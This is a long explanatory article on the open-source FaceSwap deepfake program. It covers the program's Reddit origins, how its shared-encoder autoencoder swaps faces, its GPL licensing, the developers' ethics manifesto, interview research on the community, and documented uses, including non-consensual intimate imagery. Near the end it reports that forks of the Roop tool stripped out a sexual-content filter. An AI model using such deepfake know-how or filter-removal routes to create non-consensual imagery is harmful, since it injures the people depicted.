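# FaceSwap, the open-source deepfake program on GitHub

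## How code posted on Reddit became the FaceSwap project

FaceSwap is a free program that replaces one person's face in a video or photograph with another person's. It runs on Windows, Linux and macOS. Volunteers have developed it in public since December 2017 on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a repository called deepfakes/faceswap. "Deepfakes" was the username of the anonymous Reddit user who wrote the original code. The word "deepfake" comes from that username and now covers any video, image or recording that someone has made or altered with AI. FaceSwap's developers use the word more narrowly. Their appeal for donations, *Become a sponsor to deepfakes*, describes a deepfake as the result of using AI to swap one face in a video for another.

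Face swapping is older than FaceSwap, and other programs also do it, including DeepFaceLab, an open-source rival that began in 2018. Unlike them, FaceSwap descends from the code that started the public argument about deepfakes. People first used that code largely for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual images or videos of a person, real or faked, made or shared without that person's consent. The volunteers who took over the code have since published a manifesto against such use.

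### From Reddit to GitHub

The Reddit user deepfakes became widely known when the technology site Motherboard ran its first report on AI-made pornography, which Journalism Design's *Deepfakes Chronologie* dates to 11 December 2017. By the middle of that month, the user had released the code to readers of r/deepfakes, the Reddit forum of the same name. It came in two downloads, one with only the source code and the other, about 300 megabytes, with training photographs and a finished model as well.

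A programmer with the username joshua-wu put the source code on GitHub as *deepfakes_faceswap* and kept the Reddit user's message in the README, which GitHub shows on the repository's front page. The Reddit user called the code "embarrassingly simple" and saw little point in keeping it secret. The user also wrote that other people were smart enough to finish "the rest of the owl", a reference to a joke drawing lesson that jumps from two circles to a complete owl.

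The release was indeed simple, with eight short Python files, two of them by other people. One of the two came from a programmer who had posted it on GitHub, and the other from scikit-image, an image-processing library. The Ecosyste.ms entry *deepfakes_faceswap* lists the repository at less than nine kilobytes and dates joshua-wu's copy to 15 December 2017. Academic researchers had already published on AI face swapping, but the volunteers recalled in FaceSwap's later README that the researchers' code was fragmentary and hard to run. They credited the Reddit user with combining the pieces into something that worked.

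Four days after joshua-wu's copy appeared, other programmers started a second repository, which became FaceSwap. They wrote in its early README that the joshua-wu copy "seems not active" and that nobody had fixed even trivial bugs there for days, such as a missing "http://" that broke the download links. That copy last changed on 2 February 2018, and joshua-wu never repaired the links.

The founders also had to explain why they had registered the GitHub username "deepfakes" when none of them was the Reddit user. They said that somebody would eventually have taken the name as the project grew, that the Reddit user deserved the glory, and that a familiar name would draw contributors and users to one place. They called the username a "friendly typosquat". A typosquatter registers a name that people will mistake for a better-known one, usually to profit from the confusion. The README opened with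 a notice that the Reddit user did not run the repository, and it invited that user to take it over at any time. Later versions still carry the notice.

Accounts of FaceSwap differ on whether it began in late 2017 or in 2018, but the records favour 2017. RepositoryStats' *deepfakes / faceswap* (2025) gives 19 December 2017 as the repository's first day. FaceSwap's file list of 7 February 2018 includes a file that a developer called Clorr last changed on 21 December 2017, so the first commit (a recorded set of changes) was made no later than that day. It could even be slightly older than the repository, because the founders noted in FaceSwap's first README that the opening commits were the Reddit user's original code, and commits carried over from another repository keep their old dates.

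The year 2018 probably became part of the story because the public found the program then. Star History's *deepfakes/faceswap* (2026) tracks GitHub's daily lists of trending projects. FaceSwap appeared on them once in early January 2018, then almost every day from 25 January. Motherboard had published a second report the day before, this time on FakeApp, a desktop program for people who could not write code. On 3 February, FaceSwap was the top trending Python project.

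Reddit banned r/deepfakes on 7 February 2018 for breaking its rules on sexual imagery posted without the subject's consent. Users lost the place where they had traded videos and advice, but by then the software no longer depended on Reddit. That day, Clorr and another developer, Gareth Dunstone, were fixing bugs in FaceSwap's code on GitHub. GitHub left the repository up, and for the next five days FaceSwap ranked second on its trending list for Python.

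### How the program swaps a face

FaceSwap works in three stages, which its developers named extract, train and convert.

In the first stage, the program takes pictures of two people, A and B, and finds the face in each picture. It then aligns the faces by rotating, scaling and cropping them so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in roughly the same places. With the faces aligned, the neural network doesn't have to handle every size and angle. The Reddit user's code skipped this stage and started from square faces of 256 by 256 pixels that were already aligned, in two folders named "trump" and "cage", after Donald Trump and the actor Nicolas Cage. FaceSwap's volunteers added the missing stage. On 21 December 2017, as part of that work, Clorr added a library for recognising faces.

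Training relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it. An ordinary autoencoder has one encoder, which compresses the image, and one decoder, which rebuilds it. The Reddit user's model uses a single encoder, E, for both people, but a separate decoder for each. D_A learns to rebuild A's face, and D_B learns to rebuild B's.

The network does not get to practise on clean copies. For each photograph x_A of person A, the program makes a distorted version, x′_A, by laying a grid of 25 points over the middle of the face and pushing every point a few pixels in a random direction, so that the picture bends like a reflection in a bad mirror. The network receives the bent picture and has to produce the straight one. The reconstruction loss measures how badly it fails:

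L_A = (1/N) Σᵢ | D_A(E(x′_A))ᵢ − (x_A)ᵢ |

The index i runs over the numbers that make up the picture, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and N is how many there are. The original model's pictures are 64 by 64 pixels, so N is 64 × 64 × 3, or 12,288. The code scales brightness from 0 to 1, so a loss of 0.02 means the rebuilt picture is off by an average of 2 per cent of the full range. The loss for B, L_B, has the same form, with D_B and x_B in place of D_A and x_A.

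In each round, the training program takes 64 faces of A and adjusts E and D_A a little to lower L_A, then takes 64 faces of B and adjusts E and D_B to lower L_B. It runs for up to a million rounds. E therefore trains on both people's faces, while each decoder trains on only one person's.

For the last stage, conversion, the program takes a frame of A and sends it through the wrong decoder. The swapped face is D_B(E(x_A)): the shared encoder compresses A's face, and the decoder that has only ever produced B builds a face from the result. One frame passes through the original model like this:

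| Step | Size | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A's aligned face | 256 × 256 × 3 | 196,608 |
| Central part of the face | 160 × 160 × 3 | 76,800 |
| The same, shrunk for the network | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 |
| After the encoder's first four layers | 4 × 4 × 1,024 | 16,384 |
| Bottleneck, the encoder's narrowest point | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Encoder's output | 8 × 8 × 512 | 32,768 |
| Output of D_B | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 |

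The program then enlarges the new face to 160 by 160 pixels and puts it back where the old one was. Stretching 64 pixels over 160 is one reason early deepfakes looked soft around the features. The Reddit user's script also pasted the new face in as a plain square and did not return the cropped face to the full frame. In January 2018 Clorr added a conversion method that uses a mask to limit the change to the face itself. Support for video took longer, and at first users had to split a film into still pictures with another program and rejoin them afterwards.

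B's face comes out with A's expression mainly because of the bottleneck. The encoder has to compress 12,288 numbers into 1,024, using the same weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for both people. Whatever the two have in common, such as an open mouth or a head turned to the left, is worth encoding once, in a form that both decoders can use. The features that make B look like B hardly need to pass through the bottleneck, because D_B can store them in its own weights. FaceSwap's developers give an example in a guide on the project's forum. If a person's blue eyes are looking right, the direction should reach the decoder because it matters whichever face comes out, but the colour should not, because the eye colour has to be that of the face being swapped in.

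The distortion also helps because D_B is trained to turn distorted pictures of B into undistorted ones, and A's face, once compressed, can resemble another distorted picture of B. The Reddit user's code also shifted the average colour of A's photographs to match B's before training, which removed an easy way to tell the two sets apart.

None of this guarantees that the swap will work. Neither loss includes the swap D_B(E(x_A)), and adding it would be hard because nobody has a photograph of B making exactly the face that A makes in a given frame. In principle, an encoder with enough capacity could use some of its 1,024 numbers for A and the rest for B, in which case both losses would fall but the swap would be useless. Weights & Biases' *Improving Deepfake Performance with Data* says "we hope" a shared encoder will capture expression, the shape of the mouth and whether the eyes are open. The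 Reddit user's program dealt with the problem by showing sample swaps next to the originals during training, so that its operator could decide when they looked good enough.

According to the forum guide, the swap fails if the encoder lets too much information through, because the decoder then learns to reproduce the input picture. It also fails if A and B share the whole network, including the decoder, because the model then becomes good at rebuilding either face but can never exchange them. The design therefore needs both shared and separate parts, and in the original most of the network is shared. The layer sizes in the code give about 70 million weights for the encoder and 6 million for each decoder.

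FaceSwap now offers many other models. Some use one decoder for both people and separate middle layers for each instead. Phaze-A, the subject of the forum guide, lets users rearrange nearly everything except the shared encoder, which the developers call fundamental. Their sample Phaze-A network has about 262 million weights and produces faces of 192 by 192 pixels. They estimate that doubling the resolution takes four times the memory and time. The Reddit user's design is still in the program. FaceSwap's *Original Model* (2025) has the same 64-pixel input, 1,024-number bottleneck and pair of decoders, and includes a credit to the r/deepfakes code. Its comments are unusually detailed because the developers intend it as a template for new models.

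### Licence, maintainers and releases

The Reddit user released the code without a licence, and the file list of 7 February 2018 suggests that FaceSwap still had none on the day of Reddit's ban. The developers later adopted version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use and change the code and requires distributed versions to carry the same terms. The GPL comes from the free-software movement, whose first principle, Freedom 0, is that anyone may run a program for any purpose. FaceSwap's developers can therefore ask people not to make NCII, but they cannot use the licence to forbid it. The GPL also lets anyone continue the program without them by starting a fork, a copy of the code that other people develop separately. By November 2026, GitHub listed about 13,400 forks of FaceSwap.

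The project has never had much money. In an early 2020 post on FaceSwap's website, the developers credited the project's growth to volunteers, users and donations. Several of them had travelled to Belgium in November 2019 to explain the program at Devoxx, a conference for software developers. Their GitHub sponsorship page, where sponsorships start at a dollar a month, has listed three sponsors.

The number of active volunteers has shrunk as well. Star History counts 98 contributors over the project's life, but FaceSwap's *Commit Graph* (2026) shows only torzdf's name beside every change from late August 2023 to the end of March 2026. Torzdf is a pseudonymous developer who has published the project's releases since at least February 2019.

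The largest recent change was also torzdf's work. FaceSwap had always depended on TensorFlow, Google's software library for building neural networks. With version 3.0.0, on 21 December 2025, it moved to PyTorch, a rival library that most AI researchers now use. The notes to torzdf's *Faceswap 3* list dozens of changes, including a rewrite of every model and loss function, support for newer graphics cards and a way to carry over models that users had trained with version 2.

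torzdf (2025) explained in *Faceswap Windows, Linux and macOS Installers v3.0.0* that people with AMD graphics cards can no longer use them directly under Windows and have to run FaceSwap through Microsoft's Linux subsystem. For these users, torzdf had released version 2.3.0, the last to use TensorFlow, two days earlier and kept it available without further updates.

Five months later 3.0.0 was still the newest release, though work on the code continued. In March 2026 torzdf overhauled the extraction stage and replaced the component that reads and writes video, then spent the last days of the month fixing bugs in conversion. Outside interest has continued since the burst of early 2018. At the end of July 2026 FaceSwap reached second place on GitHub's trending list for Python. By 21 November about 57,600 people had starred (bookmarked) the repository, though nobody changed the code that week.

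## The developers' ethics statement and how they enforce it

FaceSwap's README did not always include an ethics statement. An early version, *deepfakes_faceswap*, survives in an old fork. It covers how to run the program and how to contribute, and the only text under the heading "For haters" is "Sorry, no time for that." The developers wrote their manifesto later, once the program had a graphical interface and a tool for handling video.

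### The manifesto and its wording

The manifesto has four main points. The first three are that FaceSwap is not for creating "inappropriate content", not for changing faces without consent or hiding that someone has used the program, and not for any illicit, unethical or questionable purpose. The fourth is that FaceSwap is for experimenting with AI, social or political commentary, films, and other "ethical and reasonable uses". The developers promise zero tolerance for unethical use and say they intend to develop FaceSwap in a way that minimizes its potential for abuse.

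The developers spend much of the remaining text arguing for giving the program to everyone. They write that face swapping had been "like black magic" until the Reddit user's release let anyone download working code, run it and learn by experiment, without a doctorate. According to the manifesto, many of the developers don't make videos and only tinker with the code to see what it does. They complain that the press concentrates on unethical uses, but concede that people put the code to such uses immediately.

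The developers reasonably argue that people can learn from the code, but they overstate the case when they call the release the first AI code that anyone could download, run and learn from. FaceSwap depended on TensorFlow, which Google had already released as open source. The release was new in a more modest way, because it let a beginner run a complete face-swapping program and judge the result by eye.

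Old forks of *deepfakes_faceswap* show how the developers changed the manifesto's wording. In one copy, the heading is "Faceswap is not porn", and the first point is that the program is not for creating porn. A later copy spells the name "FaceSwap" but keeps that point. In a third copy, the heading is "FaceSwap has ethical uses", and "inappropriate content" replaces "porn" both in the first point and in the account of what people did with the Reddit user's code. The new wording is broader, because content can be inappropriate without being sexual, but it omits the specific abuse that made the software notorious.

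The README's wording probably changed from "porn" to "inappropriate content" around 2019. The reworded version still lists a Discord chat server and a separate GitHub repository for help, but does not mention the project's own forum, which Faceswap opened that year. The date is approximate because the volunteers may have been slow to add the forum to the README.

Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, an extract from a book by the FaceSwap developers Matt Tora and Bryan Lyon, applies the same four points to deepfakes in general. In the book, the developers say they are troubled that people have used FaceSwap unethically, whereas the README expresses concern only that people can.

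### Eleven interviews

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports on eleven interviews with people from a single open-source deepfake project. David Gray Widder, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, conducted the interviews. The researchers do not name the project. Its identification as FaceSwap is inferred from their description of a project that began with code from Reddit, uses the GPL, displays a public ethics statement on GitHub, and helps users through a Discord server and a self-hosted forum.

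All eleven interviewees were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the most common age range was 35 to 44. They had typically been programming for seven years and had been with the project for two. Some wrote or tested the code, some moderated the chat rooms or helped users, and others only used the program, as a hobby or for a living. Most interviews lasted about an hour.

The project's leaders gave Widder permission to recruit interviewees and helped to word the invitation, which one of them posted on the chat server. People who used the program to make NCII had little reason to respond. The researchers caution that what people say about themselves in interviews may differ from what they do, and that open-source communities vary too much for one to represent the rest. They also note that the community is made up of men, while most NCII deepfakes depict women. The men gave these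 interviews in 2022 or shortly before, and some may have changed their minds since.

### Banning the subject and refusing help

The leaders told Widder that they could not stop anyone from using the software. They could control their own Discord server and forum, where more than 500 users were often online at once, so they set rules there. Both had a "safe for work" policy. On the Discord server, anyone who even discussed sexual content faced a ban without further warning. Leaders had wide discretion, but they often talked about a case in private before banning someone.

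They also refused technical help to anyone making pornographic deepfakes. This can be a real obstacle, because face swaps can go wrong in many ways and beginners often need advice. Some leaders argued that they were volunteers and nobody could oblige them to teach a stranger how to put an actress's face into a pornographic film.

The rule also covered consensual pornography. One leader said he had no objection to pornography, but a request for help might concern the user's wife or a neighbour's child, and he would not spend time working out which. Some others in the community thought it acceptable to make sexual images of a person without consent as long as nobody else saw them, but the manifesto's second point plainly rules this out.

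The promise of zero tolerance is hard to reconcile with how one leader handled the program's crash logs. He sometimes learned from them that a user had been making pornography. He tried not to read those details, and he acknowledged that someone could argue he should ban such people as soon as he saw them. He kept using the logs because they helped him fix the software.

Widder and colleagues write that the community's efforts were having "clear effects". Their evidence is that users of the program agreed with the leaders and thought they were doing all they could, which does not show that fewer people made NCII. One leader admitted that people who used the program that way were "not going to tell us", so the refusal of help affects only those who reveal what they are making.

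The leaders also had practical reasons for their rules. One said the public statements were a response to Google removing the project from its search results and GitHub putting it behind a login wall. Another remembered the ethics statement as something everyone already agreed on. A leader also said he would not feel particularly bad if someone misused the program, because he was not naive, but it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached.

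FaceSwap's leaders resented a rival project whose GitHub page linked to a pornographic website and which, they said, had not faced the same restrictions. Widder and colleagues do not name the rival. Vice reported that members of the largest site for non-consensual deepfake pornography had helped develop DeepFaceLab, so FaceSwap's rules set it apart from at least one competitor.

### Does the licence tie the developers' hands?

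When Widder asked why they did not do more, the leaders usually cited the licence first. One said that free software comes without restrictions on its use, "and we can't do anything about that." But a leader who complained about this lack of control had helped choose the licence, the GPL.

By the time of the interviews, the developers could hardly reverse their own decision to use the GPL. Switching to a more restrictive licence would have needed the consent of everyone who had contributed code, many of them anonymously. Even then, copies already in circulation would have stayed under the GPL. One contributor said the only moral way out was to rewrite the whole program from scratch. A moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project", because fewer people would offer ideas and unpaid help.

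That decision was conventional. GitHub's guide to choosing a licence points only to licences that respect Freedom 0, the right to run a program for any purpose. Widder described the wider dispute in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, argues that a licence should not prohibit even the use of software for torture. It considers such a ban unenforceable, and argues that if bans did work, other developers would add their own, against war or meat production for example, until nobody could comply with them all and users went back to proprietary software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

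The Ethical Source movement instead gives priority to developers' right to decide what their work is for. Its supporters have written licences that prohibit particular uses, such as violations of human rights. Coraline Ada Ehmke, one of the movement's leaders, told Widder that companies and their lawyers care a lot about what a licence says. Anonymous individuals, who are the most likely to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) with a free program, may not. Such a licence would probably have stopped few of them, but Widder thinks it could still influence what a community considers acceptable.

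### Filters and forks

The GPL does not prevent developers from building restrictions into their own version of a program. The leaders had discussed a filter that would recognise pornographic images and refuse to process them, and a visible or hidden watermark that would mark the result as a deepfake. Many interviewees saw "no point" in either, since anyone who can read the source code can delete the code that implements it. Some also objected on principle because they thought forcing restrictions on people would mean invading their computers. One participant noted that filters are easier for apps that process pictures on a company's server, because the user never has the code.

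Another participant disagreed about the effect of a restriction. He said people who want to make abusive pornography are mostly not interested in how the program works and "just want the end result". He expected a restriction to stop many of them, though not the very good programmers. Widder expanded on this point in a podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 4*, calling such a restriction a "speed bump". He argued that preventing even a tenth of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the women it spared.

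A single good programmer can remove the filter for everybody, because users who cannot edit the code can download that programmer's fork. One leader said that adding limits would be "shooting yourself in the foot", since people would move to an unrestricted fork with no ethical guidelines or moderators.

His argument is weaker for people who make NCII than for other users. By the leaders' own account, those people already hid what they were doing, so the community's rules already had little influence over them. The greater risk is that a clumsy filter would block innocent work and drive ordinary users away too. But somebody would have to maintain the unrestricted fork, and users would have to find and trust it. Widder and colleagues list technical restrictions among the ideas worth testing and do not claim to know how long such limits would last.

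### Inevitability and the neutral tool

Many interviewees believed their choices made little difference because the technology would spread regardless. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said. They expected that people would use another program if the project shut down, and that thousands of copies would remain on private computers if GitHub deleted the code. One participant recalled that when GitHub removed a program popular with music pirates, its code spread further. Several thought laws against deepfakes would fail in the same way. One leader, discussing a probable attempt to influence an election with the project's software, said the people behind it would otherwise have used a competing program.

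The developers were right that the technique would survive without them. But Widder replied in the Open Source Initiative interview that software gets better because people work on it, and that open-source projects are usually short of volunteers. A developer who stops or works on something else can therefore slow the technique's improvement. FaceSwap's own history supports him to some extent, since torzdf has made nearly all the recent changes alone. However, abusers could have used DeepFaceLab whatever FaceSwap's volunteers did.

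The manifesto also weakens the inevitability argument, because in it the developers credit one person's release of code with opening AI to everyone. If a single release could do so much for learning, it is hard to argue that releases and improvements have no effect on abuse.

Contributors have also argued that the software is only a tool. One compared the project to a paint manufacturer, whom nobody blames for an offensive picture, and several others compared it to Photoshop. FaceSwap's appeal for sponsors, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, similarly states that the developers create the software and other people create the deepfakes.

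This rightly puts much of the responsibility on the person who makes the abusive video, but the design of the software matters too. Designers make some uses easy and others hard. Widder's example is a gun, which a person could throw like a Frisbee, but not very well. Widder and colleagues also cite the philosopher Bruno Latour, who argued that an object's design invites certain kinds of behaviour. FaceSwap's developers accept as much when they promise in their manifesto to develop the software so as to minimise abuse, since they could not keep that promise if the tool were perfectly neutral.

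### Teaching doubt, and relying on difficulty

Some participants argued that more deepfakes would make the public safer. A leader called this "inoculation", saying that people who see face swaps in satire learn not to believe every video. Another participant asked Widder to imagine that only a few rich experts had Photoshop. The public would then rarely see doctored photographs and would be easier to fool with one.

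This is a plausible defence against political fakes, but widespread doubt also does harm. One interviewee feared a future in which nobody could trust video evidence. Doubt also protects victims of NCII much less, because a sexual deepfake of a celebrity can humiliate her even when viewers know it is fake.

Others took comfort in how hard it was to make a good deepfake. One man had put President Biden's face on a singer from an internet meme. He admitted the results were not great, and he doubted that anyone with a political agenda would put in much more effort. Another pointed to the cost of graphics cards with enough memory. A minor contributor guessed that the developers kept the program difficult on purpose, to deter people with bad intentions.

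A leader contradicted him, telling Widder that his own aim was to make a forbidding branch of computer science as accessible as possible. The leaders were also working to make the swaps more realistic. Success would remove the obstacle that reassured their users, which was the skill and money needed to make a deepfake. That obstacle was never reliable, because people with skill and money can still lack scruples, and it doesn't stop anyone from using services such as the website in Jezebel's *Deepfake Porn Is Getting Easier and Easier to Make*, which asked its users for only one photo of a face. The argument that difficulty limits misuse is also hard to reconcile with the one about inoculation, which depends on deepfakes being common.

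### Harm from faulty code and harm from use

Widder and colleagues explain the developers' position by distinguishing two sources of harm. Implementation harms come from faults in a program's code or data, and developers can fix them without changing what the program is for. Use harms come from what people do with a program that works as intended. The researchers treat the two as ends of a continuum.

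When anyone can read the code and see who wrote each line, somebody may notice a privacy leak or a biased calculation and fix it. One interviewee gave the example of a closed-source face-swapping app, based on the Reddit user's algorithm, whose maker had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it to earn money using other people's computers. A miner is much harder to hide in a program whose source code is public.

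Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) differs from a software bug because the program that produces it may be working correctly, and better code only makes the fake more convincing. The GPL grants the right to use the program as well as inspect it, so a person who wants to abuse it gets a working tool without having to build one. Every line of the developers' code is public, but the licence doesn't make users' activity visible, and the developers usually don't know who is using the program or why. The crash logs were an exception, but the leader who read them treated them as a way to find bugs.

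The researchers acknowledge that the distinction is less clear in practice, because changes to code can also change behaviour. A pornography filter or a watermark is part of the implementation, but its whole purpose is to influence how people use the program. A simpler interface also influences use, and it helps both students and abusers.

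## What people have made with FaceSwap

Most of what we know about FaceSwap's output comes from people who chose to name the software they used. Researchers who build deepfake datasets routinely do this, and journalists and hobbyists often do too. People who make non-consensual intimate imagery have good reason not to, so the records of this use, the most harmful one, are the poorest.

### Non-consensual intimate imagery

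One of FaceSwap's leaders learned from crash logs that some people have made pornography with it, but nobody has counted them. Widder and colleagues cite an earlier case study of posts on Reddit and GitHub, which found a tension between moderation and the open-source ethos. It concluded that the deepfakes project had intentionally spread to places with little moderation, and that this had let people go on making NCII. The claim about intent is harder to accept than the claim about the effect, because FaceSwap was already on GitHub seven weeks before Reddit banned r/deepfakes, and its founders said they started it because bugs were being neglected. The study covers a series of related codebases and doesn't give any one codebase's share of the NCII.

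Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) classed 96 per cent of the deepfake videos they found online as non-consensual pornography, which is the best-known figure in this area. Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, published their report, *The State of Deepfakes*. They found 14,678 videos, nearly twice the 7,964 they had found in December 2018. Websites dedicated to deepfake pornography hosted 13,254 of the videos, and mainstream pornography sites another 802. On the five largest dedicated sites, every person depicted was a woman. GBV Learning Network's *What You Need To Know About Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* points out that the total is too low, because people also share deepfakes in private messages.

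Ajder and colleagues counted videos by hosting site, so their figures don't show how many were made with FaceSwap. They also charted the popularity of two unnamed face-swapping projects on GitHub by the number of stars each had. Starring a repository takes one click and doesn't show what, if anything, the person made with the software.

In their README, which survives in a 2021 fork, *DeepFaceLab*, DeepFaceLab's developers claimed that "more than 95%" of deepfake videos were made with their program. That would leave less than 5% for FaceSwap and all other programs combined. But the claim is advertising, with no count to support it. It also can't reliably be combined with Deeptrace's figure to estimate how much NCII came from FaceSwap, because the two numbers are from different years and the mix of pornography and other videos may differ between programs.

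The strongest published evidence linking FaceSwap to NCII on a large scale comes from MrDeepFakes, the largest public site for sexual deepfakes until it closed in May 2025. For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), Han, Li and colleagues collected the site's public records in October and November 2023, when it hosted about 43,000 videos of some 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. They report that makers used DeepFaceLab or FaceSwap for most of the deepfakes there.

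The study by Han and colleagues still doesn't give FaceSwap's share, because they downloaded no videos and relied on the site's forum, including 25 guides and tutorial threads, for information about software. Everything they counted there suggests that DeepFaceLab was well ahead. Members linked to its repository 203 times, its main guide had two million views, and its creator appeared to be an active member with a "Developer" badge. The researchers also list a "FaceSwap" among tools that need very few pictures, but this is probably a different program, since the one at deepfakes/faceswap needs a great many.

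Forum members gave several reasons for preferring DeepFaceLab. It ran on weaker computers and coped better when something partly hid a face. They also mentioned that FaceSwap's developers refused to help with sexual material, so the rule probably pushed some people towards DeepFaceLab. Those people could still get help on MrDeepFakes, where four in five question threads received a reply, typically within about three and a half hours. Han and colleagues conclude that denying technical support "is not a viable intervention". That seems right for anyone who found the forum. People who gave up after being refused help on FaceSwap's Discord server would not appear in the data, and nobody knows how many there were.

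The site's rules allowed deepfakes only of celebrities, defined by follower counts. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95.3 per cent of them women, and found that 271 fell far below the thresholds. They found no online presence for 29. Two uploaders had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of them little known outside the country.

Research on the people depicted describes trauma, damaged reputations and lost income, and Han and colleagues stress that these harms don't depend on how realistic the fake is. Widder and colleagues cite work that found anxiety, illness and job loss. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that people who post the images often include identifying details, which exposes victims to extortion, stalking and humiliation among people they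 know. A woman in her forties told the Washington Post that she wanted to "tear everything off the internet" but knew she couldn't, after someone used her social media photographs for a fake video (The Daily Dot, 2019). Sex workers whose bodies appear under another person's face have not consented either, and Han and colleagues count them among those harmed.

MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed a bill against non-consensual intimate imagery. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the two events together reduced deepfake activity on three other forums, which they followed for 48 weeks. They used posting in each forum's other pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without either event. Actual activity matched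 or exceeded the estimate on all three forums, with no sign of a lasting fall. On one forum the rise began before either event, so users moving from MrDeepFakes can't explain all of it.

### Parody and journalism

The best-documented single video made with FaceSwap is an experiment by Timothy B. Lee, a technology policy reporter at Ars Technica. In December 2019 he put the face of Data, the android in *Star Trek*, on Mark Zuckerberg in footage of Zuckerberg testifying before Congress. According to the Daily Dot (2019), Lee gathered hours of footage and cut it down to nine minutes of Data and seven of Zuckerberg. FaceSwap turned these into thousands of pictures, and Lee deleted the bad ones by hand, leaving 2,598 of Data and 2,224 of Zuckerberg. He then rented a computer with four professional graphics cards and let the program train for a week.

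The project took two weeks, and the rented computer cost $552. The result was recognisable, but the Daily Dot judged it "far from convincing". It was Lee's first attempt, and he may also have had too few pictures. Moderators on MrDeepFakes advised collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the person whose face is to appear, with a good range of angles and expressions, and Lee had fewer than 3,000 of Data. Still, he was a technology reporter with a budget, and most people who downloaded FaceSwap in 2019 would have struggled to do better.

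In January 2019, a Reddit user called VillainGuy posted a video that put the actor Steve Buscemi's face on the actress Jennifer Lawrence as she answered reporters' questions at the 2016 Golden Globes. The Daily Dot reported that VillainGuy had made it with a free tool called "faceswap", a high-end graphics card and hours of programming. The name and date fit FaceSwap, though the article doesn't link to the repository. Because the video took hours of programming, it shows what a skilled user could do with the software rather than what it produced by default.

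Nobody took the video for real footage. Buscemi said "I've never looked better" when he saw it on Stephen Colbert's talk show, according to KQED's *Can California Crack Down on Deepfakes Without Violating the First Amendment*. Videos like this one and Lee's are still hard to reconcile with the manifesto's rule on consent, because people who make fun of public figures seldom ask them first.

The software company Oracle used FaceSwap in a walkthrough showing how to train a deepfake on its cloud service. The walkthrough includes advice on reading the loss values and a comparison of graphics cards with ordinary processors.

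Examples like these can show that a use exists, but not that it is common. In Deeptrace's count, only 4 per cent of deepfake videos, or roughly 600, were not pornographic. Not all of the famous parodies were made with FaceSwap. DeepFaceLab's README lists well-known YouTube channels among that program's users, including Ctrl Shift Face and deeptomcruise, which is devoted to a fake Tom Cruise.

### Fakes for training detectors

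FaceSwap's use in research is much easier to establish, because the researchers named the repository and described their settings. For *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) built a large collection of fakes to train and test detection software. They altered 1,000 real YouTube videos, containing 509,914 images, with four different methods. This produced 4,000 fake videos with more than 1.8 million manipulated images, over ten times as many as any comparable public collection had at the time.

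The researchers used the code at deepfakes/faceswap for the method they called "DeepFakes". They kept its default training settings but replaced the manual selection of training pictures with an automatic loader, because there were too many videos to sort faces by hand. They had to train a new model for every pair of videos, and they also released the models so that others could make more fakes of the same people without repeating the training. FMI Data Index's *Face Forensics++ Benchmark Dataset* puts the number of models at 1,000.

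The collection also has a category called "FaceSwap", but it comes from an unrelated repository, MarekKowalski/FaceSwap, according to the reference list in an earlier version of the paper by Rössler and colleagues. Kowalski's program uses conventional computer graphics to find landmarks on the face, fit a three-dimensional template to them, and blend the source's face onto the target with some colour correction. It needs no training and runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Detector scores reported for "FaceSwap" in this collection therefore refer to Kowalski's program, and the results for deepfakes/faceswap are under "DeepFakes".

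The researchers also tested how well people could tell real images from fakes. They showed 204 participants, most of them computer science students, 60 images each for a few seconds at a time. Half the images were real, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The participants judged 68.7 per cent correctly when the images came from uncompressed video, but only 58.7 per cent when heavy compression had blurred the detail. In the earlier version of the study, which had three methods and a separate group of 143 participants, the best neural network was right about 99.4 per cent of uncompressed images and 85.5 per cent of heavily compressed ones, compared with 72 and 61 per cent for the participants.

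Those scores somewhat overstate the detector's ability, because it had trained on fakes made with the same programs and compressed to the same level. The same network's accuracy fell to 78.3 per cent on a harder test of 700 images, which Rössler and colleagues had resized and compressed in ways they did not disclose. The source videos were also easy material, because the researchers had removed clips in which something covered the face and needed faces that looked almost straight at the camera. Other angles made the swapping programs fail.

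Even so, other researchers adopted the collection widely. *Attending Generalizability in Course of Deep Fake Detection by Exploring Multi-task Learning* (2023) still called it the most popular deepfake dataset four years later. Many detectors have therefore been trained partly on FaceSwap's output from around the end of 2018.

### One photograph instead of thousands

Besides the pictures, FaceSwap still requires a graphics card with at least four gigabytes of memory. According to Packt's *Technical requirements*, training on an ordinary processor is likely to take months. Newer programs avoid most of these demands because their developers train a general model in advance, and the user supplies only one photograph of the face to be inserted.

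Han and colleagues found such tools already well established on MrDeepFakes in 2023. Of the 141 GitHub repositories that members had linked to, 17 held programs designed to work with little data. The best known was Roop, a "one-click" face swapper with a built-in filter against sexual material. Members had linked to nine forks of Roop, and seven of them got around the filter. The FaceSwap leaders were therefore right that someone would simply remove a filter. But the researchers studied a forum for people who wanted sexual deepfakes, so they could not see whether the filter had stopped anyone less determined.

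In 2023 the quick tools handled simple videos well and complicated ones badly, so the market on MrDeepFakes had split into cheap, fast fakes and expensive custom work by people with large sets of pictures and experience with the older programs. Sellers asked an average of $87.50 per video, and moderators warned buyers against anything under $50.

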